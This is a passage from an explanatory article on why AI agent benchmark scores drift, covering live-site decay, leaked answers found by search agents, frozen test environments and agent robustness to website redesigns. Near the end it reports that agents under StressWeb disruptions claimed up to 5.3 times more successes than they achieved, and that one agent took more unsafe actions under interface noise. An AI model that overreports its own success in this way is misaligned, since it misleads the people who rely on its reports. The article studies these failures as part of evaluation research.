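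Drift alone cannot account for the 18-point gap, though the websites had time to change between the two tests. Before calculating their scores, OpenAI removed 35 broken tasks, and Akkil and colleagues rewrote theirs, using date templates to keep the bookings in the future. Counting all 35 removed tasks as failures would lower OpenAI's score only to 82%, leaving a gap of about 14 points. A redesigned site could have made some of the remaining tasks harder for Operator, but too much else changed to measure that effect.

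The revised benchmark also has a different set of 535 tasks. Akkil and colleagues estimated that about 15% of the original tasks needed little or no work on a website, because a model could answer from memory or with a simple search. They removed a question about the men's 100-metre world record, for example. One of the new tasks is to find Adobe's earnings press release for the fourth quarter of 2023 and report its earnings target for the next quarter. Harder replacements would lower an agent's score even if no website had changed.

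Emergence WebVoyager also has stricter rules. An agent on the original benchmark could leave the starting website and look for the answer elsewhere, but on Emergence WebVoyager an answer from anywhere other than the named site is a failure. Some rules may have helped Operator, though. People could solve CAPTCHAs on sites that a task depended on, and testers could repeat a run after an outage.

OpenAI used the AI model GPT-4o to judge the runs, whereas Akkil and colleagues had two people assess each task against written criteria. The two people agreed 95.9% of the time, which shows that the criteria were clear but not how GPT-4o would have judged the same runs. Rescoring the saved recordings with GPT-4o would give an estimate of how much of the difference in scores came from the judges. To isolate the effect of the tasks, a tester would need to run the same version of Operator on both task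 lists in the same week.

Each team also had an interest in the outcome. OpenAI was launching a product, and most of the auditors worked for Emergence AI, which makes the competing Agent-E. OpenAI warned that WebVoyager results from different times, with different tasks removed, may not be directly comparable, so the gap isn't evidence that it inflated its figure. For a buyer who wants an agent to book hotels, the 35% on Booking.com is probably more useful than either average.

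### When judging comes late

A score can also depend on how long the tester waits before judging the outputs. In the EverydayBench experiment described earlier, the mean score of one saved set of outputs fell by 7.6 points in 30 days, including six points in the first 20 days.

The decline followed from how Huang and colleagues defined success. Their tasks let agents choose their own products, properties or travel plans, so there was no fixed answer key. A rental listing might confirm the agent's quoted rent on Monday but show a different figure three weeks later. The agent's answer was correct when given, but would now be wrong for a user who relied on it. If a cited page couldn't be opened, the checker recorded the claim as unverified rather than false.

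This could distort a comparison that takes several weeks to run. If one agent finishes 20 days before another and the tester judges both when the second finishes, the first would lose about six points, assuming its answers age as quickly as those in the experiment. The tester can avoid this by judging each output immediately or by saving the cited pages with it.

The stable ranking of three agents mentioned earlier comes from runs that Huang and colleagues judged promptly. They did not test whether the ranking would hold if judging were delayed. It might not, since a delay could lower the score of an agent that quotes many prices and availability dates more than the score of one that relies on stable facts.

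### Answers that leak onto the web

Agents that search the web can score higher on an older benchmark because its answers may have spread online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025; not the Han who developed WebFovea) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on well-known sets of exam-style questions. The researchers logged every source the agents retrieved and looked for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets. Each agent retrieved a copy with the answers for about 3.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, and about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

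The leaked questions might have been easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak added roughly half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam ($0.034 \times 15 \approx 0.5$). Even a difference that small can decide first place on a leaderboard.

Their detector recognised only Hugging Face addresses containing a benchmark's name, so it missed copies on other sites. In another test, they limited the agents to pages published before the benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests later pages had helped. Some of those pages may have contained legitimate information, so the whole drop can't be attributed to leaked answers.

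Restricting access to the original dataset doesn't solve the problem. Humanity's Last Exam was behind an access gate on Hugging Face, but other users had downloaded it and uploaded open copies. Some had removed the canary string, a marker meant to help AI developers keep the text out of their training data.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that leaks are much more common on older tests. The researchers ran an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. They distinguished between finding an address that pointed to a benchmark, finding the text of a question, and finding the question together with its answer. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answer to 24% of the questions. Its current answer was correct 19% of the time when it found the leaked one, and 79% of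 the time one turn later.

The leaks had a smaller effect on the final score, because the agent could have answered many of the leaked questions anyway. It got about 95% of the leaked questions right, compared with 84–90% of the questions for which it found neither the text nor the answer. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leaks added one to three points to its MedMCQA score.

Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall accuracy of 24.8% and its accuracy of 20.8% on questions where no suspicious address turned up. However, the agent found the actual answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points. Suspicious addresses are a poor measure of inflation, since on two of the study's six benchmarks the agent did worse on questions where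 they appeared.

Frequent leaks can have little effect on a score. Gemini Deep Research, Google's search agent, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. It answered 99% correctly with web search and 97% without it, so the leaks can hardly have raised its score much. An agent that knew less medicine could have gained far more from the same pages.

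An ordinary search engine can also find leaked answers. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), researchers searched for the opening words of 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. For 13.8% of them, the short extracts in the top five results contained much of the question and the exact text of the correct answer.

These studies used exam questions, and the size of the effect on live website tasks is still unclear. Skyvern published its entire WebVoyager run, including the agent's actions and results, along with its updated tasks. The original WebVoyager rules let an agent leave the assigned website, so it could find such material while searching. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* describes a less deliberate form of exposure, in which an agent's searches leave traces on the web that later agents can find and use.

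Developers therefore have a reason to keep their runs private, but outsiders need to see them to check the scores. Akkil and colleagues ask for recordings or full sets of screenshots. Han and colleagues released their own logs but warned that shared logs can spread a benchmark's answers further.

Leaks and drift can also mask each other's effects on scores. As a live benchmark ages, impossible tasks lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so an agent may get the same score a year later even though both problems have grown. If a leaked answer is out of date, an agent that copies it will match the old answer key and pass, while an agent that reads the current page correctly will fail.

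## Does freezing the test environment solve the problem?

Testers can avoid many of these distortions by freezing the environment. They then test every agent in $\mathcal{E}_{d_0}$, a copy made on day $d_0$, instead of the changing $\mathcal{E}_d$ of a live site. Two agents tested a year apart can then use the same files, websites and tools. But an environment has several layers, and testers often freeze only some of them.

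### The layers of an environment

Testers often start with a container image, a package of system files, programs and task data from which a computer can start any number of identical copies. An image's owner can move its name to a newer build, but a tester who requests the image by its digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, gets exactly the same files or an error message. The image doesn't control the machine's speed or memory, though, and programs inside it can still download things if the tester leaves the network on. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the services that run containers differ in how they enforce memory limits and handle networks.

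Programs also depend on packages, pieces of code that other people maintain. If the recipe for an image calls for the newest version of a package, a build in June may differ from one in March. Pinning means naming an exact version instead. It works only if the tester also pins the packages those packages need and the old versions are still available. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *BeyondSWE* that many older code projects no longer ran because packages had disappeared or system libraries were missing. They had an AI agent repair each set-up, saved the commands that worked as a new recipe, and ran the tests five times to remove unstable tasks.

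Testers can easily forget to freeze the system clock. A container normally takes the time from the computer it runs on, so a frozen booking site still opens on today's date. If the tester sets the clock back to the same date for every run, "next weekend" always means the same two days. This works only inside the frozen environment, because live sites still use the current date. A browser whose clock is years behind may also refuse to connect securely to a live site because the site's certificate appears not to be valid yet.

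Agents change the data on WebArena's self-hosted websites when they place orders and write posts, so testers have to reset the containers before evaluating each new agent, according to *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024). Testers can also have trouble setting up the sites. *WAREX* (2025) left out WebArena's map tasks for this reason. It also used REAL, whose replicas of sites such as Amazon and Uber need no set-up because they are already online, but testers then depend on whoever hosts them.

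Recorded API responses cover only requests that somebody has already made, and a new agent may send a different one. A fixed document collection gives every agent the same texts to search, but the software that ranks them must also stay the same, and testers must still be able to get the collection. *Web$hell* (2026) covers only 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified because the researchers could not download the copy of Wikipedia needed for the other 23. They also lost questions from a live benchmark because some pages had disappeared or no longer contained the answer.

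### Terminal-Bench: fixed images, open internet

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, is an example of a partly frozen environment. Its first version, released in May 2025, included a task to download a YouTube video. Merrill and Shaw (2025) explain in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that YouTube kept changing its defences against automated visitors, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. Version 2.0 dropped the task in November 2025. Its developers thoroughly checked the new set of 89 tasks, by hand and with AI models, and supplied prebuilt images with fixed contents, but they left internet access on.

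Within months, the project's public trackers listed more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to audit the benchmark. The agents collected the reports and earlier runs, looked for faults and drafted repairs for the maintainers to review. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks and released the repaired set as version 2.1 in May 2026.

The audit sorted the defects into three types, and some tasks had two of them. In 16 tasks, the checker didn't match the instructions. For example, one checker required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte unchanged, which the instructions didn't mention. In 12 tasks, something outside the image had changed, such as a package version, a public API or a web page. In eight, the limits on time, memory or processors were too tight for a correct solution to run reliably. Terminal-Bench (2026)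 had counted nine tasks with changed external dependencies when it announced version 2.1, three fewer than the later paper.

Twelve tasks out of 89 is a lot for six months. The half-life formula from earlier gives

$$r \approx \frac{-\ln(77/89)}{0.5} \approx 0.29 \text{ per year}, \qquad h \approx 2.4 \text{ years},$$

or about 3.3 years with the lower count of nine. Both figures are close to the estimates for tasks on live websites. They are probably a little too short, because the makers built the images some time before the release. Still, fixing the image seems to have given little protection to the tasks that reached outside it.

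However, the audit counted a task as "broken" by drift only when its reference solution, a stored script known to solve the task, stopped working. Unlike a script, an agent can often look for another download site when a link is dead. To check how much this matters, the table takes the pass rates that Buchanan and colleagues give for each repaired task and averages them by type of defect.

| Defect | Tasks | Average pass rate, version 2.0 | Average pass rate, version 2.1 |
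|---|---|---|---|
| Drift only | 8 | 45% | 40% |
| Drift, and instructions that disagree with the checker | 4 | 38% | 55% |
| Instructions that disagree with the checker, no drift | 12 | 27% | 54% |
| Tight resource limits only | 4 | 36% | 41% |

On tasks where drift was the only defect, the average pass rate fell after the repair. Part of the fall comes from one task, overfull-hbox. Its environment had failed to build properly, so the checker had nothing to compare the agent's work against and passed outputs that the repaired checker rejects. The other falls are small and may be due to chance. Most of the overall improvement came from fixing defects that had probably been there since release. On five tasks, agents passed at most 15% of attempts in version 2.0 and more than half after the repair, mainly because the old checkers had rejected valid solutions. Those five tasks account for about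 63% of the total change in pass rates.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, with the largest gain going to Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, which climbed three places. The two weakest agents lost ground, perhaps because most of the repaired tasks were hard ones that they would have failed anyway. The order of the agents changed much less than the scores did. A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, and here it was 0.958. The usual formula is

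$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places that agent $i$ moved and $n$ is the number of agents. With $n = 19$ and no ties, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved one or two places. Anyone who wanted to know roughly which agents were strong could have used either version. A buyer choosing between two neighbours on the leaderboard could have picked a different one.

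Even with identical files, the time limit can determine whether an agent passes. Over half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in a harness called Terminus-2 than in OpenAI's Codex, and most of that gap closed when it had up to 32 times as long. An agent's speed depends partly on how quickly the model's provider sends replies, so a busy server could presumably lower a score even on a frozen task.

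The Chinese AI company Z.ai had already released its own repaired edition of Terminal-Bench 2.0. By Buchanan and colleagues' account, its changes to the environment alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. When an instruction and a checker conflicted, Z.ai rewrote the instruction to state what the checker required, while version 2.1 more often changed the checker to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues argue that Z.ai's method reveals part of the answer. To address drift, they removed outside dependencies where possible and pinned the rest. Pinning extends the freeze, but they expect other dependencies to break. Terminal-Bench now updates its tasks continuously and numbers the versions so that testers know when to rerun an agent.

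### Do accepted solutions keep their verdicts offline?

The obvious next step is to switch off the network. In coding tests, this also stops agents from looking up the published fix. But a correct solution may need a package that nobody thought to store.

In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing network access on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent changes the code of a real software project and tests check whether the change works. They reran the tests offline on changes that the benchmark had already accepted. Of the 281 changes they could evaluate, only 59 ran under a different configuration offline. All 59 were in the programming language Go, and all were still accepted.

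That is encouraging, but 59 is a small number. If the true rate of wrongful rejection is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 59 independent cases is $(1-p)^{59}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/59} \approx 4.95\%,$$

so a loss of four in a hundred would be hard to rule out. The cases weren't really independent either, since they came from only 25 tasks. Treating each task as one case raises the limit to 11.3%, this time for the share of tasks with a rejection. Ding and colleagues also had to leave out one Go task because its own reference solution failed offline. The result therefore applies only to tasks that can be graded without a network at all.

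A second method of freezing did worse. In this method, the tester stores all the packages that the reference solution needs, rather than using only what the image already contained. Ding and colleagues tested it on 11 Go tasks where it might cause trouble. The reference solution passed on every task, but the tests rejected six of 15 solutions that the benchmark had accepted. On one task, solutions from three different models had each used a version of a small library that the reference solution didn't use. All six rejected solutions passed once the researchers supplied the packages those solutions needed. The researchers deliberately chose risky tasks, so six in 15 isn't an estimate of how often this happens, but the results show that checking a frozen test with the reference solution alone isn't enough.

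Ding and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with published results from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites itself. They reran 1,929 evaluations of its many versions, six times each, and in 23 cases, or 1.2%, the new verdict differed from the one its creators had published. Nine of these cases involved tests that fetch a page from the internet, which the offline rerun blocked. Seven followed a change to the list of tests that a solution had to pass. The remaining seven have no known cause and did not recur on a second machine. In another comparison, rebuilding the images changed 16 verdicts, which is a reason to keep the image itself as well as its recipe.

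The ranking of the three variants of the system did not change. The best variant had solved 100 tasks and the second-best 87. If the lead had been only one or two tasks, the ranking might have changed.

A frozen test environment can still give wrong verdicts, because freezing preserves any defects the tests had at launch. Ding and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken, partly because their tests reject working code.

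### Self-hosted websites

The same division appears on websites. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. These included 23 from WebArena, which uses self-hosted copies of websites, and 23 from AssistantBench, which sends agents to the live web. Five of the 23 verdicts were wrong on each benchmark. The wrong verdicts on AssistantBench all came from broken tasks, with causes such as a search engine that had stopped working or a CAPTCHA. Those on WebArena were all checker errors, including one where the checker failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations.

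With such small samples, the true share of wrong verdicts could be from about 10% to 42% in either group, and the review didn't check for mistaken passes. The difference in causes is still what one would expect, because freezing removed the dead links and CAPTCHAs but couldn't fix a bad checker. Freezing can also preserve an impossible task, such as an OSWorld task that requires the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery.

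*WebArena Verified*, the corrected release mentioned earlier, kept the self-hosted sites unchanged but clarified ambiguous instructions. It also replaced checks that searched for a fragment of text with ones that recognise the same value in different formats. For tasks that change something on a site, it now checks the site's stored data. With these changes, correct work by the one agent tested was marked as failure about 11% less often. The release also has a subset of 137 difficult tasks that costs 83% less to run than the full set.

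Evaluations that use the same copy of the sites may still check results differently. *Surfer 2* (2025) evaluated an agent on WebArena with a system that can combine checks of the final page with a vote among five AI judges, and gave the agent extra starting instructions for each category of site. The agent's score isn't directly comparable with one from WebArena Verified's programmed checkers.

The most ambitious set of copies so far may be in *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), which has 108 long office and professional tasks and 31 self-hosted websites, including an email service, a bank and a visa office. The tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. The designers avoided live sites partly because nobody can reproduce an account's history there. Before each run, the set-up program loads a structured file that describes each site's starting state, such as the messages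 in an inbox. The checker reads the site's state at the end. Each run has its own identity, so several agents can use one site at the same time without seeing each other's changes.

Most of the replicas have invented names. The Gmail replica is called MailHub, partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't go to the real Gmail by mistake.

A frozen site can still change during a test. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent fills in a purchase order while a manager posts messages that raise the budget and change the approved supplier, and every agent gets the same messages.

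Some parts of the test are still not frozen. Agents can search the real web, as they could in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and AI judges decide about 12% of the total score. Another AI model plays the user when an agent asks a question. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used the official release dated 24 June 2026, with its tasks, files, virtual machine and websites, but ran the judge and the simulated user on the same model as the agent it was testing. Another team could use the same release with a different judge and get a different score.

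### Stored and simulated API responses

According to *LiveMCPBench* (2025), most benchmarks of tool use avoid real APIs because the APIs change too often. ToolBench, from 2023, was an exception and used thousands of public APIs. When Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested these APIs for *StableToolBench*, only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Most of the other calls failed because the API was unavailable, and some because the tester lacked permission. Agents' scores on ToolBench had also fallen.

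Their replacement is a server that stands between the agent and the APIs. It handles each request in up to three steps:

1. It looks for a stored reply to exactly the same request.
2. If there is none, it tries the real API.
3. If that fails, an AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes a plausible reply from the API's documentation and up to five stored examples.

The server also saves each new reply for reuse. When the researchers disabled half of the working tools, agents' scores hardly changed, whereas similar failures had lowered scores considerably on the original benchmark.

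An unchanged store of replies covers fewer requests over time because newer models make different ones. For models whose earlier runs had helped to fill the store, about 97% of requests matched a stored reply. For two newer GPT models, the figure was between 76% and 91%, depending on the method. As agents differ more from the ones that filled the store, more of each test will rely on real APIs or invented replies. Saving the new replies helps, but testers then need to agree on which version of the store they are using.

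Guo and colleagues asked three people to compare real and simulated replies from 70 APIs, and they could not reliably tell which was which. But a convincing reply can still be wrong, and the researchers' own standard required only that a simulated weather service give a reasonable temperature, not the actual one. A later paper, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), scored simulated replies from 0 to 100 on the sequences of words they shared with the real ones. GPT-4o scored between 10 and 15. A smaller model, trained on about 95,000 requests and replies, scored 74 to 86 on successful requests to APIs it had seen in training and 36 on ones it had not. A low score may reflect a harmless change of wording or numbers, but the drop on unfamiliar APIs suggests that the smaller model had partly learned how particular services behave, which it couldn't work out from documentation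 alone.

The simulator can change as well. Guo and colleagues warned that OpenAI might change GPT-4 Turbo without changing its version number. When they tried two versions and two settings of it, the same agent's score varied by up to about four points. Testers can avoid that problem by using a trained model that they can download and keep. They also need to keep the judge the same. *Notation Matters* (2026), which used StableToolBench to compare data formats, had GPT-4 judge some models and a DeepSeek model judge the rest. This was fine for comparing formats within one model, but it would not be fair for comparing the models with each other.

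### The cost of a frozen copy, and the case for live tests

An agent can do well on a frozen copy of a site and fail on the live site after a redesign, as in the booking-site example from the first section. WebArena's shop and forum date from 2023, so they differ more from real sites each year, even though the scores remain repeatable.

Copies also cover few sites because each one takes work to build. WebArena has six and OSWorld 2.0 has 31, many of which appear in only one task, while AssistantBench draws on 258 real websites. A developer can tune an agent to a few fixed sites, which would raise its score without making it much better elsewhere.

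Designers of frozen environments also deliberately leave out some of the obstacles found on live sites. A self-hosted shop normally has no CAPTCHA, doesn't block the tester's network and doesn't go down for maintenance. An agent that passes every task there may still fail a customer whose travel site blocks it.

These are good reasons to test on live sites, and He and colleagues chose live sites for WebVoyager on similar grounds. A CAPTCHA or an outage that stops the agent is a real failure from its user's point of view. Dong and colleagues add that looking things up is part of the ability being tested on the live web, so they recommend putting dates on tasks and answers instead of cutting off access. A live test is also the only one of these methods that can reveal a change nobody foresaw.

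Failures on live sites are hard to interpret. If one agent meets a CAPTCHA on Tuesday and another doesn't on Wednesday, the gap in their scores may be luck, and testers can't recreate Tuesday's conditions to check. A tester who cares about outages can instead add them to a frozen site at the same moment for every agent, as OSWorld 2.0 does with its mid-task messages. One OSWorld 2.0 task has a moving advert that the agent must close before it can book a hotel. Designers could also add blocked pages and server errors. *TimeWarp* goes further by offering several versions of each site.

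This answers the complaint about missing nuisances fairly well, but designers can only add problems they have thought of. It seems best to compare agents and diagnose failures on frozen copies, then run a smaller live test shortly before deployment to see whether the agent works on the sites its users will visit. Chance failures matter less in the live test because it doesn't have to rank agents.

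Agents that will work inside one commercial product can also be tested on the product itself. WorkArena does this with ServiceNow, a platform for office administration. As *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes, it uses the real, unmodified software on remote servers, so it can't be reset exactly, as a self-hosted copy can. Dong and colleagues reviewed 24 of WorkArena's recorded failures and found no wrong verdicts, though one case was unclear. Its checkers read the product's own records, and the sites aren't open to the public as a shop's site is. A company that plans to use an agent in such a product could test it in a separate account there and would see the vendor's updates as they arrived.

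## Do agents still succeed after a website is redesigned?

If a site deletes a feature that a task needs, every agent will fail the task, so failing it is not evidence that an agent is weak. A redesign leaves the task possible. For example, when a shop hides its search box behind a magnifying-glass icon, customers can still find and buy the same shoes. In the notation used earlier, $\mathcal{T}$ has changed, but some series of actions still leads to success. An agent that succeeded on the old design may or may not find those actions.

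Testing this properly requires giving an agent the same task, with the same data, on both the old and new designs. This is rarely possible on the live web, because the old design disappears and the products and prices change too. Researchers have instead rebuilt one site in several designs, or altered the pages of a copy.

### One site in six designs

*TimeWarp*, by Md Farhan Ishmam and Kenneth Marino, has three self-hosted websites. Wiki contains articles from Simple English Wikipedia, News resembles the BBC's site but uses Wikinews articles, and Shop sells about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. Each site has six versions of its interface. Versions 1 to 5 recreate designs from about 2000 to 2025, and version 6 is a plain design from no particular period. Agents get the same 231 goals on every version, which makes 1,386 tasks. One goal is to order the cheapest nuts in the shop and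 report the confirmation code.

The articles, products and goals stay fixed, so a consistent difference in results between versions must come from how the pages look or behave. In version 1, Wiki's search box is at the bottom of the page and finds only exact titles, while later versions suggest titles as the user types. In version 5, News hides its search box behind an icon and Shop shows pop-up adverts.

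An agent can receive each page in one of four forms:

- The page code (HTML) is the text from which the browser builds the page.
- The accessibility tree is an outline of the page's headings, links and buttons, which browsers also supply to screen readers.
- A screenshot is a picture of the page as a person sees it.
- A marked screenshot adds a label to each element that the agent can use, so the agent can refer to the label instead of a position on the screen.

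The table gives the success rates (%) of Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model that can read both text and images.

| Input | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page code | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 | 7.4 |
| Accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 8.1 |
| Screenshot | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Marked screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 |

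Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents using images are more vulnerable to redesigns than agents using text. The 18.8-point range supports this, but some of the other ranges need careful interpretation. Results with plain screenshots look the most stable only because the agent almost always failed with them.

Chance could also explain much of the variation with text. The published figures imply that each agent attempted 103 test goals three times on each version, or 309 attempts. At a success rate of 24%, the standard error of one version's score is at most about

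$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{309}} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}.$$

Even if the versions are equally difficult, chance alone separates the highest and lowest of six such scores by about 2.5 standard errors on average, or six points. The observed ranges of 7.4 and 8.1 points are not much larger. Chance explains less if the agent always solves some goals and never solves others. The versions may still differ slightly in difficulty, since this model did worst on version 5 with both kinds of text, and so did Qwen-3 4B Thinking, a text-only model.

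The advantage of text also depends on the versions compared. From version 4 to version 5, the change closest to a redesign that an agent might meet today, the model lost 8.1 points with the accessibility tree, 7.2 with marked screenshots and 4.2 with page code. Most of the 18.8-point range comes from the model's very low scores on the oldest designs. Another model, Gemma-3 12B, varied by almost the same amount with marked screenshots (7.4 points) as with page code (7.2 points), although its average score was lower with the screenshots.

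People completed 97.1% of the goals on every version. The figures are identical partly because of how the study tested people. Participants first tried each goal on one randomly chosen version, then repeated on all six versions only the goals they had failed and those the researchers considered harder. The researchers therefore seem to have assumed that easy goals stay easy on every design. Even so, people had little trouble with designs on which the agent almost always failed.

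Ishmam and Marino also count "flips", meaning goals that an agent solves on at least one version and fails on at least one other. For Qwen-3 4B, another text-only model, the flip rate was 75%. That sounds like strong evidence that the design matters, but suppose the agent had a 20.4% chance on every goal, which was its average score, and made one attempt on each of six identical versions. The expected flip rate would be

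$$1 - 0.796^6 - 0.204^6 \approx 75\%.$$

Real goals differ in difficulty, so luck probably accounts for less than this. Six runs on a single version would show how much less.

### Training on a single design

Developers can improve an agent by training it to imitate recorded runs. Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B on runs by GPT-5, a larger model, and then tested it on new goals. All the agents in this table read the accessibility tree.

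| Training data | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

The agent trained on version 1 did steadily worse as the design became less like that version, falling from 23.0% on version 1 to 9.7% on version 5. It scored only one point higher than the untrained agent on version 1 but nine points lower on version 5, so the decline came mostly from ability it lost on unfamiliar designs. Two other models trained on version 1 also did worst on version 5, though their scores didn't fall steadily in between.

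An agent trained on five versions scored about 30% on every version, including version 6, which it had never seen. But it also had about five times as many runs to learn from, so the variety of designs may not explain the whole result. In a separate experiment, more runs from a single version brought little further improvement, which suggests that variety helps, although the agents in that experiment also differed in how much of each recorded response they learned from. The same training didn't help every model. On version 6, it raised Llama-3.1 8B's score from 0.8% to 26.2%, while Qwen-3 4B Thinking's fell from 29.5% to 27.9%.

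If a developer trained an agent on the website design used in a test, the agent's score may fall further after a redesign than the score of an agent that did equally well but had broader training. Buyers should therefore ask developers whether they trained the agent on that design.

### How much can small models tell us?

The models in these tables have 4 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. Ishmam and Marino chose open models because they needed access to the weights for training. Their only indication of how a stronger agent would do is a small trial in which GPT-5 succeeded on 60–70% of a subset of tasks across the versions. GPT-5 also completed 757 of the 768 training tasks, but it was given plans that people had refined and told the expected outcomes, so that isn't a fair test of whether it could handle a redesign.

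Low scores also make the ranges hard to apply to stronger agents. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on the old design, and the new one adds an obstacle that it overcomes with probability $c$. Its success rate falls from $p$ to $pc$, a loss of

$$p(1-c).$$

A weak agent with $p = 0.2$ and $c = 0.6$ loses 8 points. A strong agent with $p = 0.9$ and $c = 0.95$ loses 4.5 points, but it loses 18 if it overcomes the obstacle only 80% of the time. A strong agent can lose more points but is probably better at overcoming the obstacle, so its range could be wider or narrower than those in the tables.

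The versions are also further apart in time than most redesigns. Wiki's version 4 represents Wikipedia from 2005 to 2022, and News jumps from 2016 to 2024. Models have probably seen far more pages from recent years than from 2001, so some of the failures on old designs may reflect unfamiliarity. Agents in use will instead have to handle future designs.

### Stronger agents on altered pages

Several studies from 2026 tested larger models by altering working pages, although none took an agent through successive real designs of one website. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks and disrupted one stage of the agent's work at a time: how it sees the page, what its actions do, or whether they take effect. The scores, averaged over eight models, are the percentage of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, so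 an agent can earn credit without finishing a task.

| Change to the site | Average | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 55.0 | 55.5 |
| Decoy and redundant elements in the page code | 49.8 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| Actions fail at random | 46.1 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| Elements moved, rotated or resized | 45.8 | 41.6 | 49.1 |
| Pop-up windows | 43.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3 | 39.0 | 29.0 |
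| Some buttons need a double click, with no notice | 26.2 | 28.9 | 23.4 |

Changing what a click does harmed agents much more than changing how the page looks. People passed every checkpoint under every condition, and an unannounced rule requiring double clicks added less than one step on average for them. Websites seldom require double clicks, so this change is harsher than an ordinary redesign. A more likely change would be a filter that used to work immediately but now needs a click on "Apply". A notice about the new rule helped some models more than others, raising Claude Opus 4.5's score by about ten points and GLM-4.6V's by almost nothing.

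The agents also became worse at noticing their own failures. In the worst case, they claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved. A company that relies on an agent's own reports could miss the damage from a redesign.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in this group of studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in seven agent systems with 42 kinds of disturbance, including delayed pages, fake search bars and covered buttons. Each agent had three attempts at a task and passed if any succeeded. Every system did worse with the disturbances, but by very different proportions. Self-Operating Computer fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, while the WebVoyager agent fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. Both ran on GPT-5.5, so the harness must account for much of the difference. The agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 also became less safe, with the share of runs free of unsafe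 actions or consequences dropping from 98.6% to 78.6%.

Visual disturbances reduced success rates the least, and timing disturbances reduced them the most. Under visual disturbances, success rates generally fell less for agents that click on positions in a screenshot than for several agents that select elements from the page's structure. This is the opposite of what one would expect from *TimeWarp*. Wu, Zhang and colleagues call the pattern exploratory because the systems differ in many other ways, but it is still a good reason not to assume that text-based agents always cope better with redesigns.

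Tests on phone apps come a little closer to a real change of layout. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) switched apps to a tablet layout, a dark theme or Chinese, and also reworded the instructions. The tablet layout lowered scores the most. On the benchmark's measure of stability, the best model scored 15% and most scored zero. If that measure requires success under the original conditions and all four variations, an agent with an independent 60% chance of success each time would score only about 8%, even if the variations made the tasks no harder.

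### Changes that make software easier

A new design can also help an agent. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash with 255 tasks on four real releases of each of six desktop programs. They kept the tasks, harness and checkers the same. Both models did better on the newest release than on the oldest in all six programs. In the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 33% to 65%.

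One QGIS task was to colour a map of countries by economic output, using intervals of equal width. In the old release, the agent had to construct eleven intervals itself, and it failed after 33 turns. The new release has a single operation for this, and the agent finished in 11 turns.

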